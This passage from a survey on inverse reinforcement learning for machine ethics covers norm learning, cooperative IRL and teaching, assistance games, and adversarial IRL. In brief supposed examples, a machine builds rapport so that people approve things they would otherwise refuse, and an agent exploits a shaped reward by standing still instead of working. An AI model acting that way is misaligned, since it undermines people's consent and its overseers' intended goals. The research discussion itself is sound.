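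In the last case the machine learned a policy that was wrong in some cells, and it assigned the remaining 0.066 to the false norm of avoiding the good cell. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that one of the algorithm's settings caused this. The layout may also have contributed, because the good cell is next to the bad one and a demonstrator who stays well away from the bad cell will seem to be avoiding both.

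Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their violation cost depends mainly on how long a violation lasts, and that real moral norms probably don't work this way. The measure suits promises even less. Suppose Ana promises at eight, gives the half away at nine, and the colleague returns at one. Leaving out the time step in which she promises removes the duty, so the violation cost is at most one time step, however long the colleague goes hungry. The algorithm also needs a list of possible norms in advance, and its running time grows exponentially with the length of the list, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes it impractical for real systems.

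One of their suggestions is to have the machine invent new dilemmas and ask people, or other agents, to resolve them. A machine can also learn norms from what people tell it. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) does this and uses logic to detect conflicts between the norms. To resolve a conflict, the machine can consider which norm came first and whether one covers only part of what the other covers.

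### Norms that depend on the context

A different approach keeps rewards but switches between them. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, a 2020 conference paper by Guo, Wang and colleagues, separates the state of the task from its social context. Each norm has its own reward function over task states. A neural network takes in the state and the context and scores each norm's relevance. The machine then acts on either the sum of the rewards weighted by these scores or the reward for the most relevant norm. The method learns the rewards and the scores together from demonstrations.

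Planning separately for each reward function takes much less computation than adding the context to the state. In one of the researchers' simulations, a robot waiter crosses a 15-by-15 room to the kitchen, serving guests who want something and avoiding those who don't. If each of five guests either wants something or doesn't, there are 32 possible contexts. Adding the context to the state multiplies the computation needed for planning by about 1,024, because by their estimate it grows with the square of the number of states. Planning separately multiplies it by only six, the number of reward functions.

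After learning from 500 simulated demonstrations, the waiter behaved much like the demonstrator. In a harder simulation, a supply car had to reach a marathon runner who stopped for a break and stay out of the way of one who ran past. With five supply points, the new method learned to help while rarely getting in the way. Bayesian IRL, an older method, helped less often and did not learn to distinguish the two cases. The new method's run time grew linearly with the number of guests or supply points, while that of three older methods grew exponentially.

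However, Guo and colleagues assume that the machine can observe the context and doesn't change it by acting. Their waiter can always see who wants a drink, whereas the care robot has to remember who consented. A promise also breaks the second assumption, because Ana's own action creates the duty. Their method makes it easier to use a lot of social information, but someone still has to record what was said.

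### Exemplars or ordinary people

All these methods assume that the demonstrator's conduct is worth learning from. Arnold and colleagues illustrate the risk with a simulated shopper who wants a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to them. The penalty for being caught stealing is 100. Buying the trinket is therefore worth 30. Stealing it is worth more whenever the chance of being caught is below 30%, so an IRL learner that watched this shopper would learn to shoplift.

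Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, propose that machines learn from moral exemplars, people of outstanding character. They follow Aristotle, who thought that practical wisdom comes from experience and from observing wise people rather than from general rules. They suggest applying IRL to accounts of exemplary lives, such as Plutarch's biographies, the Bible and reports about Muhammad. Each culture would choose its own exemplars, perhaps democratically.

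They recognise that these records are probably too small and describe situations too unlike ours. For example, if a biography records ten occasions when someone could have shared, and they shared on nine, their true rate of sharing could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Biographers are also more likely to record a remarkable sacrifice than the many ordinary occasions when the same person did nothing special, and IRL needs data on both.

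Berberich and Diepold therefore propose a "modern Plutarch", in which large numbers of people respond to a set of test situations. They expect participants to behave better than in everyday life because the participants know that someone is recording them. Being recorded would improve their conduct but make it harder to interpret, since they may be behaving well to win approval.

Records of ordinary people are much easier to collect than records of exemplars. The cooking-game agents learned the average conduct of a group, and ethics shaping assumes that typical conduct is mostly ethical. An average includes everyone's lapses, but it can help distinguish duties from extraordinary acts. Arnold and colleagues note that norms range from basic decency, such as helping a child who has fallen in the street, to extraordinary acts, such as finding homes for hundreds of refugee families. If most people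 help the child and very few house the refugees, that is some evidence about which of the two people regard as a duty. An exemplar does both, so a learner that watches only exemplars can't tell which is the duty. For example, a household robot that learned from someone who gave away most of their possessions might give away its owner's possessions too.

A sensible compromise might be to choose people who are good at a particular role, such as experienced nurses, whose colleagues and patients can judge their work. There are enough of them to provide data, and their routine work is as informative as their best work. But choosing them still requires a view of what good nursing is.

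### From what people do to what a machine ought to do

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that observation alone can't supply that view. They distinguish values as what people happen to prefer from values as ethical principles that someone can defend with reasons. IRL can find evidence only about the first, because, as Hume pointed out, no "ought" follows from facts alone. For example, we can't conclude that Ana or a machine should share just because Ana shares her lunch on 80% of days.

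They argue that choosing less biased people doesn't solve this problem, and cite studies in which professional ethicists' judgements were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. If a machine derived its ethical standards from the data and then used those standards to judge the data, its reasoning would be circular.

The best reply is that the designer supplies the "ought" by choosing the demonstrators. The full argument is then:

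1. Ana acts on certain values when she shares food and keeps promises.
2. In these matters, the machine ought to act on the values that Ana acts on.
3. The machine therefore ought to act on those values.

This argument is valid. The designer supplies the second premise, which is an ethical judgement, and IRL only has to help with the first, which is factual.

Kim and colleagues consider a similar premise, that "machines ought to have our values no matter what". They agree that it would connect the facts to an ethical conclusion, but ask what justifies it. This is a fair challenge to a premise that endorses everything everyone does, but a weaker one to a premise about chosen people in a particular role, which a designer could support with reasons. Kim and colleagues' own principles also need justification, which they say they don't attempt in the paper.

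But by choosing Ana, the designer endorses whatever the learner picks up from her, including prejudices that neither of them has noticed. The designer can read a written rule before adopting it, but can check Ana's values beforehand only if the learned reward is easy to interpret. The is–ought objection therefore doesn't rule out IRL, but it means demonstrations can't justify the choice of demonstrator.

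Kim and colleagues propose that principles should decide what is ethical, while data about people establish the relevant facts. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier called this kind of approach "anchored", in contrast to "mimetic" approaches, which imitate people. One of their principles is that an agent's reasons must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. For example, an ambulance might plan to use its siren whenever doing so would get it there sooner, even without an emergency. If data suggest that drivers would start ignoring sirens once every ambulance did this, the plan violates the principle and is unethical.

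IRL could help here by predicting how drivers would react. But the test applies to a plan together with the reasons for it, so Kim and colleagues require the part of the machine that makes ethical decisions to use explicit rules. A policy trained on a learned reward doesn't come with reasons to test.

### Values without a common scale

In the essay *The Specification Trap* (first posted in December 2025), Spizzirri (2026) questions whether there is a single reward function to find. The essay draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A utility function assigns every outcome a number and so ranks any two outcomes. If Berlin is right that some conflicting values have no correct ranking, no utility function can represent human values completely. Spizzirri also rejects assuming that people have a utility function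 and estimating it from data, because the assumption is itself an ethical commitment.

Bowling and colleagues' result depends on the same assumption. The first of their four axioms, completeness, requires that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They distinguish indifference from having no preference, and mention justice and mercy as virtues that may not be comparable.

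The difference could show up in behaviour. Suppose that when Ana has promised her lunch to her colleague and the visitor is really in need, she keeps her promise half the time. A learner would infer that the two options are equally good. If the visitor's need then grew by an amount worth 1 on the learner's scale, the learner would predict that she helps the visitor 73% of the time. If she has no common scale for loyalty and compassion, she might go on choosing each half the time until the need became extreme. That pattern would be evidence against a single Boltzmann-rational reward, though an observer would have to rule out that she hadn't noticed the change.

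Several separate value scores, like those for the firefighters, represent plural values better than a single number. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem, since the machine must eventually choose one action, and that takes a weighting, an arbitrary choice or a person's decision. This is true, but people are in the same position. Ana has to do something with the lunch even if neither option is better, and either choice may be acceptable. A machine could reasonably choose either option too, provided that nobody mistakes the weights inferred from her choices for the correct trade-off between loyalty and compassion. Berlin's view is therefore a small problem for copying or predicting what people do, but a bigger one for recovering their values, because a learner would infer a precise trade-off where the person has none.

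Spizzirri objects more broadly to fixing a machine's values and never revising them. Spizzirri accepts that this is often adequate for tools with a limited task and human supervision, but not for highly autonomous systems that change the world they were trained for. For example, a machine might learn to ask for explicit approval before doing anything important, then become so good at building rapport that people approve things they would otherwise have refused. Demonstrations recorded before such machines existed would show people asking for consent, but not what to do when the way a machine asks makes people more likely to agree.

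## The human as a cooperating teacher

Most of the demonstrators discussed so far pursued their own goals while a machine observed them. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from them has a reason to act differently, just as a cook works differently when giving a lesson than when making dinner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it.

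### One reward, known to one player

A cooperative IRL (CIRL) game has states, transition probabilities and a discount factor, like any Markov decision process. It also has separate sets of actions for the human and the robot, and a set of possible reward parameters, Θ. At the start, one parameter, θ, is drawn from a prior distribution that both players know, but only the human learns its value. At every step both players act, see each other's actions and receive the reward that θ assigns to those actions. The robot can base its choices on the states and actions it has seen, but it never sees the rewards.

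Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) corrects a flaw in the simple plan of learning a person's reward function and installing it in a machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot built this way, after watching people get coffee in the morning, would want coffee for itself. In a CIRL game, the robot is rewarded when the human gets coffee. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the rules don't require either.

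The robot in this game also serves the person it learns from. It would help Ana share her lunch, but it would help a selfish colleague keep theirs, so the designer's choice of person still matters.

Games in which two players know different things are usually very hard to solve, because each has to reason about what the other knows. CIRL is easier because θ is the only secret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single imaginary coordinator can replace the two players. The coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step:

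1. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "fetch bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup".
2. The human, who knows θ, applies the rule.
3. The coordinator sees what the human did and updates the probability of each possible θ.

This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one decision-maker who can't see the whole state of the world. The robot can therefore act optimally knowing only the current state and the current probabilities, without remembering how it arrived at them. The solution describes the best the pair could do if they agreed on their policies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow their half of the agreement, but they think the solution might help people teach better.

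### Paperclips and staples

One of their examples shows why acting as a plain expert may not be the best way to teach. A human first makes two paperclips, one paperclip and one staple, or two staples. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

A plain expert maximises the value of their own two items. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. They make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour should respond as follows:

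- **After two staples**, θ could be anything from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25. On average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.
- **After two paperclips**, the same reasoning leads to 90 paperclips.
- **After one of each**, θ must be 0.5. Ninety of either item are worth 45 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 50 of each.

Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

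| Human makes | Robot makes | Value of human's items | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 and gets 4.1 more from the robot. For any θ, making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. Making one of each leads to 51 of each, which are worth 51 whatever θ is. The mixed choice is best when 51 is at least as large as both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which is when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

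A robot that knew the human was choosing this way would still give the same three responses, so neither player could gain by changing policy. Averaged over every possible θ, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.27, and all of the gain comes from people who are nearly indifferent. The gain matters more for learning values than this average suggests, because a plain expert who thinks two considerations count almost equally makes the same two staples as someone who cares about only one of them.

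Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid, with simulated humans. The human steers the robot for the first half of the game, and then the robot starts from a random place and acts alone. The reward depends on 3 or 10 features of each location, and the robot infers the weights by maximum-entropy IRL. The teaching program chooses the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

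where φ(τ) lists the path's feature counts and φ_θ lists the counts that the robot would expect from someone whose reward weights are θ. The first part is the reward along the path, the second is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading impression, and η sets the balance between them.

In one example, the plain expert goes straight to the most rewarding place and stays there, so the robot learns where that place is and little else. The teacher visits both rewarding areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot learned more accurate rewards and behaved better when it learned from the teacher than from the expert. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a slightly imperfect human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, many reward functions predict the same path, so the teacher can't show it which one is right.

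### Signals in the kitchen

The coordinator's solution assumes a perfectly rational human. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes a Boltzmann-rational human, who values an action by how well the team can expect to do after it, given what the robot will infer from it. The higher the parameter β, the more reliably the human picks the better action. The robot uses the same choice rule to interpret the action. Because the human's action and the robot's interpretation depend on each other, the algorithm searches for a policy and an interpretation that are mutually consistent.

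Their test is a simulated kitchen in which the human wants soup or salad but cannot tell the robot which. Both meals need tomatoes and toast, but only the salad needs spinach. The robot initially believes that the human probably wants salad. At the second turn, the human waits. A robot using ordinary IRL still believes this after the wait. From the same behaviour, a robot that expects to be taught infers that a human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it makes soup.

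With four recipes and no initial suspicion about which one the human wants, the pair made the right meal this often:

| How reliably the human picks the better action | Ordinary IRL | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

These are large improvements, but each simulated human behaved as the robot expected. The comparison also changes the human and the robot together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

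Fisac and colleagues add that several codes may work equally well. If a human can press a red or blue button to ask for a red or blue object, the obvious code is to match the colours, but the opposite code works just as well if both players use it. People tend to settle on the obvious code. The meaning of a moral signal is often less obvious, since a person who goes quiet at a suggestion may be objecting to it or only thinking it over.

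The coordinator's method is also slow. If the human has three possible actions and there are six recipes, the coordinator must consider 3⁶ = 729 rules for the human at every step, and each new recipe triples the number. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this search. A plan for the robot specifies how it will respond to each human action, so the algorithm can calculate the human's best action for each recipe and ignore every rule that assigns the human a different action. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal. With three recipes, the new method took 0.11 seconds and the old one took 394.5 seconds. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The calculation also works for imperfect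 humans, as long as their choices depend on how valuable each action is.

The solutions include actions that make sense only as signals. In one task, a human who wants tomato soup starts with tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would only lose time if the human were working alone, but here choosing any ingredient might confuse the robot about which meal the human wants.

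Much of the benefit disappears if the human doesn't teach. In a test with four recipes, robots trained for CIRL succeeded more than 90% of the time with simulated humans who taught, even imperfectly. When the simulated human acted as though alone, the robots succeeded about 70% of the time if the human was perfectly rational and about 40% if not.

### Whether people teach this way

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) used experiments first published in 2016 to test whether people change their behaviour when they teach. In their model, a good teacher picks the demonstration that best separates the right answer from the alternatives. For example, 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely as random samples of even numbers, but a learner who saw only 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that the lesson was about the number two.

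In a simple test with three possible goals on a grid, people showing the task took the more informative route to a goal on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task.

The second experiment is closer to teaching values. Each of 58 participants crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each tile colour (orange, purple and cyan) could either be safe or lose the player two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants only had to score points. The others also knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus. Those who were only playing took efficient routes, while those who were teaching crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and sometimes went back and forth between two safe colours.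 An ordinary IRL algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers, even though it does not model teaching.

A cooperating teacher could help reveal prohibitions that ordinary conduct doesn't. Scobee and Sastry's method missed a ban on a move that nobody had any reason to make. A teacher could choose a destination for which that move was the obvious shortcut, and conspicuously take a longer route. But Ho and colleagues' participants believed they were teaching a person, and people may teach a robot differently.

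### When the robot misjudges the teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study what happens when a robot is wrong about whether someone is teaching it. In their example, the robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking uses it half the time, while a teacher always uses it to show the robot that it is allowed.

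Suppose the robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3. If it assumes the person is a teacher, the probability falls to zero. If the person was in fact just walking, the robot has then ruled out something that may be true, and no later evidence can change a probability of zero. If the robot instead mistakes a teacher for someone just walking, it is left too unsure, but each further walk on the pavement makes it more confident.

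Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations have a fixed order in any game where both players share the payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, they are:

1. The human teaches and the robot expects teaching.
2. The human teaches and the robot expects a plain expert.
3. The human acts as a plain expert and the robot expects one.
4. The human acts as a plain expert and the robot expects teaching.

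The proof relies on two facts. First, no robot does better than one that correctly expects which kind of human it has, a teacher or a plain expert. Second, when the robot expects a plain expert, teaching works at least as well as plain expertise, because Milli and Dragan define teaching as an improvement for that robot.

They then tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations. As the theorem predicts, the robot built to expect teaching did worse with people who were just playing than the ordinary robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, it had no advantage even with people who were teaching. The ordinary robot did slightly better with them too, although the difference was not statistically significant.

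Part of the explanation is that people varied. The plain-expert model better described 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the robot that expected teaching fell to 90% accuracy. That would still have been better than the ordinary robot, so real people must have departed from the teaching model in other, unidentified ways.

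A more accurate model of people did not help either. An equal mixture of the teaching model and the plain expert model predicted the demonstrations far better than either alone, but a robot that used it inferred the rewards no better. Milli and Dragan use an invented example to show that better prediction can even lead to worse inference. Three observed actions come from people who hold value A and six from people who hold value B. The same ambiguous action accounts for one of the three and two of the six. A model that correctly gives this action a probability of one third in each group puts even odds on whether a person who took it holds A or B. A less accurate model, in which people who hold B choose it two thirds of the time, gives odds of two to one for B, which matches the data.

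The accurate model does worse here only because the robot starts with even odds on A and B, although twice as many of the observations come from B. With the right starting odds, the accurate model would do better than the other one. The general warning still holds, because a model can also predict well by capturing habits unrelated to anyone's values, such as which way people tend to turn.

### A case for expecting a teacher

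Milli and Dragan conclude that ordinary IRL may be the safer choice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue the opposite, because in some situations a human cannot correct an ordinary robot at all.

In their example, a human and then a robot each add one block to a stack of two. One design needs both new blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 25% for the side design, and the human, who wants that design, puts a block at the side. A plain expert who wanted the mixed design would also do this half the time, so the robot's estimate rises only to

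0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still considers the mixed design more likely and puts its block on top. If the human had put the first block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also produces the mixed design. Nothing the human does can lead to the side design. The same thing happens whenever the robot's starting probability for the side design is below one third.

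A robot that expects a teacher reasons that anyone who wanted the mixed design would have put the first block on top to avoid confusion. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the side design, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces the best possible pair of policies in any game where every goal ends up with its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The reasoning is also quick to compute, but they tested it only in calculations on the block example, without human participants.

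The block example can be used to compare the two mistakes directly. If a quarter of people want the side design, the pair builds the right thing this often:

| | Robot expects a plain expert | Robot expects a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Human acts as a plain expert | 75% | 62.5% |
| Human teaches | 75% | 100% |

The results follow Milli and Dragan's order, but that doesn't settle which robot to build. A robot loses 12.5 percentage points by wrongly expecting a teacher and 25 by wrongly expecting a plain expert, so in this example expecting a teacher gives better results on average if more than a third of people teach. The theorem supports the ordinary robot only for a designer who wants to guard against the worst case. For other designers, the choice depends on how people behave, and the coloured-tile data suggest that many people don't follow the model of a good teacher.

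Milli and Dragan also suggest making robots that are easier to teach. Teaching by demonstration becomes easier if the person knows what the robot is missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that, before requesting a demonstration, explains which features it needs to see. Its user study compares this with a request that has no explanation and with one that follows a display of the robot's current behaviour. The study measures success by how well the reward learned from each participant's demonstrations performs under the true reward.

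### Assistants for larger tasks

Early CIRL experiments had at most a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) applied the idea to a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

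They simplified the problem by fixing a model of the human first and then training the assistant to be the best partner for it. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The model they chose combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. The assistant's neural network learns to predict both the blueprint and the human's next action, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

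With the simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's work from 245 actions to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

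This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while still unsure of a person's goal, but weaker evidence about deliberate teaching. In the formal setup, the simulated human's actions depend only on the state of the building and the goal, not on what the assistant believes, so any teaching has to come from habits in the recordings. The participants also had a blueprint of what they wanted, which people don't have for their values.

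Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar game, where the actions are chat messages. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game to help language-model assistants decide whether to ask a question or act at once. The method needs no further training. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much better it could act after each answer, and asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble of asking.

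Suppose Ana asks an assistant to order lunch for a colleague who is equally likely to be vegetarian or not. The right meal is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Ordering at random is worth 0.5 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if Ana can swap a wrong meal for the right one and lose only 0.1, ordering at once is worth 0.95 on average, so the assistant should order without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found this pattern in a question-answering test, where asking often added nothing if the user could easily correct the answer afterwards. Many ethical mistakes can't be corrected easily, which is a reason to ask more often.

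On a test of household planning, their assistant satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. It asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. A language model simulated the users' answers. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a model of the user that differed from the one producing the answers, which made the test harder than the simulated kitchens, where the robot's model could be exactly right.

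The two players may also have to develop their signals as they go. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play many rounds, with a human preference that can change between rounds. They give efficient algorithms for both players that, over time, earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The human's algorithm changes its signals only rarely, so the assistant can keep up.

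However, their assistant sees the reward after every round, which the robot in the original game never does. That is reasonable for a task with a score. But an assistant that could see how well each of its actions served the person's values would have much less need to infer those values from behaviour.

### What the teacher has to know

Teaching may have an advantage for ethics that none of these tasks test. Ana normally eats alone on Fridays because she is tired. If she is teaching, she can make the effort to share on Friday as well, so her demonstration shows what she endorses without the lapse. If she is sincere, the robot can learn something about her values that her ordinary conduct doesn't show. CIRL assumes she is sincere, because the human and the robot share a reward, which rules out a human who wants to mislead the robot.

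Teaching also requires an audience. Ana could show the machine that she leaves food in the fridge for her colleague anonymously, but because the machine would be observing her, it would still be unclear whether she cares about the colleague or about being seen to be generous.

The teacher can convey only values that the designer has included among the possibilities. If the office worker in the paperclip example mostly wants the robot to be quiet, none of the three choices can communicate this, because θ describes only a preference between paperclips and staples. Including the right reward may not be enough either. In the block example, an ordinary robot that initially gives that reward a low enough probability will build the wrong thing despite a perfect demonstration.

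CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. Someone who hasn't yet decided how much they like paperclips might make one of each to keep their options open. The robot would infer that they value the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. If the person later realised that their θ was 0.8, they would have been better off with 90 paperclips, worth 72. A person who has no fixed trade-off between two values, such as loyalty and compassion, has no θ to communicate. A robot could allow for undecided teachers by waiting or asking after an ambiguous choice, but it would need a model of how undecided people behave.

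## Adversarial training, disagreeing experts and human opponents

In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the opponents are two parts of the learning program. One is a policy that produces behaviour, and the other is a classifier, a neural network that learns to tell this behaviour from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator is not an opponent and only supplies recordings. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced an early method of this kind in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They assume that the learner can't ask the demonstrator for more data during training.

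Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) write in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* that adversarial IRL uses human experts as an "adversarial means" rather than as expert teachers. However, in the methods usually called adversarial IRL, the human is simply an expert to learn from. People have deliberately opposed a learning robot in at least one experiment, but the robot was not using IRL.

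### Copying behaviour with a classifier

Ho and Ermon objected that IRL is an indirect way to imitate someone. Maximum-entropy IRL has to solve a reinforcement-learning problem every time it adjusts the reward, and the final reward still doesn't specify how to act. They proved that if the learner may choose any reward function, a policy trained on the result takes each action in each state exactly as often as the demonstrator does. A designer who only wants the behaviour can therefore match these frequencies directly, without learning a reward.

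Exact matching is useless when recordings are limited, because the machine would have to avoid everything the recordings happen not to contain. Generative adversarial imitation uses a classifier to measure the mismatch more loosely. Suppose Ana shares her lunch on 80% of days and the current policy shares on half of them. If a perfect classifier is shown equal numbers of days from each, it gives a shared lunch a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62%, of being Ana's. It gives a lunch eaten alone a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. Training rewards the policy for days that look like Ana's, so it shares more often. Once it shares on 80% of days, both probabilities are 50% and training no longer favours either choice.

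By then the classifier contains no information about what Ana values. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it can't serve as a reward function, because it outputs one half for every state and action. Ho and Ermon were only trying to copy behaviour, so this wasn't a failure by their standard.

### Reading a reward off the classifier

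Fu and colleagues changed the form of the classifier so that a reward is left over when the contest ends. In their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), the probability that an action is the demonstrator's is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is a score that a neural network learns. The program knows π exactly, so it only has to learn f. Training goes as follows:

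1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that the classifier gets better at telling these recordings from the demonstrator's.
3. Compute the policy's reward for each action, ln D − ln(1 − D). This simplifies to f − ln π(a | s), so the policy earns the score plus a bonus for varying its choices.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, and return to step 1.

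The formula already accounts for how often the policy takes the action, so f has to represent the demonstrator's tendencies. In Ana's case, the classifier gives the correct 62% for a shared lunch only if exp(f) = 0.8. When the policy matches her behaviour and the output is 50%, exp(f) is still 0.8. The scores for sharing and eating alone are therefore ln 0.8 and ln 0.2, the same as in the earlier reward that only restated her policy.

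Fu and colleagues recognised the problem, and found that a machine trained on such a score in a changed environment often just mimics the old behaviour. They therefore split the score into two learned parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping. The hope is that h will absorb any shaping and leave g as the reward. Under four conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the long-run value of each state plus a constant:

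- The true reward depends only on the state, and the designer gives g the same form.
- Each action has one certain result.
- All the states are linked. Two states count as linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.
- The contest has run to its end, so the policy matches the demonstrator and the classifier is as good as possible.

At the end of adversarial training, f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probability, which for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the true reward and V is the long-run value. Suppose g and h differ from r and V but give the same f. For a given state s, the only part of the difference between the two expressions for f that can vary with the action is γ[h(s′) − V(s′)], so this term must be the same for every state that s can lead to. The links between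 states extend this equality to all states. The difference between h and V is therefore constant, and so is the difference between g and r.

The condition about links is the least intuitive. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with a checkerboard on which every action moves the agent to a neighbouring square. White squares lead only to black ones and black only to white, so no square links the two colours. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and we add 9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 10 from that of every black one. The bonus on each white square cancels the discounted penalty on the next black one, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. All routes from the same starting square change by the same amount, so behaviour gives no evidence against the new reward. But if the agent later becomes able to stay where it is, it can collect 9 at every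 step by standing on a white square, and it may never do its job. If the demonstrator had also been able to stay put, all the squares would have been linked and AIRL could have ruled this reward out.

### Tests in changed environments

The demonstrators in Fu and colleagues' experiments were programs trained on known rewards. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, acting in one particular state gave a reward of 1, and there were no other rewards. AIRL recovered this reward when g could depend only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped version, and a policy trained on it in a new environment did only slightly better than acting at random.

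They also changed the environment in two larger simulations. In one, they moved a maze wall to block the old route, and only the state-only version of AIRL still reached the goal consistently. In the other, a four-legged robot learned to run and then lost the use of two legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3, while the policy copied by generative adversarial imitation scored −58.8. The result shows a clear advantage for learning a reward over copying actions, and the experiment is a better test of that advantage than any on ethical behaviour described so far. But a robot trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so less than half of the achievable performance carried over.

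Restricting the reward to states can also make the imitation worse. On four standard tasks with no change of environment, AIRL without the restriction did about as well as generative adversarial imitation. On one of these tasks, a simulated runner, the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8 and the state-only version scored 891.9. A designer who wants a guarantee of recovering the reward may therefore have to accept a poorer imitation.

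### Later criticism of the recovery theorem

Kang argues that all four conditions are essential, because dropping any of them brings the ambiguity back. He also notes that the contest yields only the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities, which an economist would get by estimating how often the demonstrator takes each action. The restrictions on g and h are needed to turn this into a reward.

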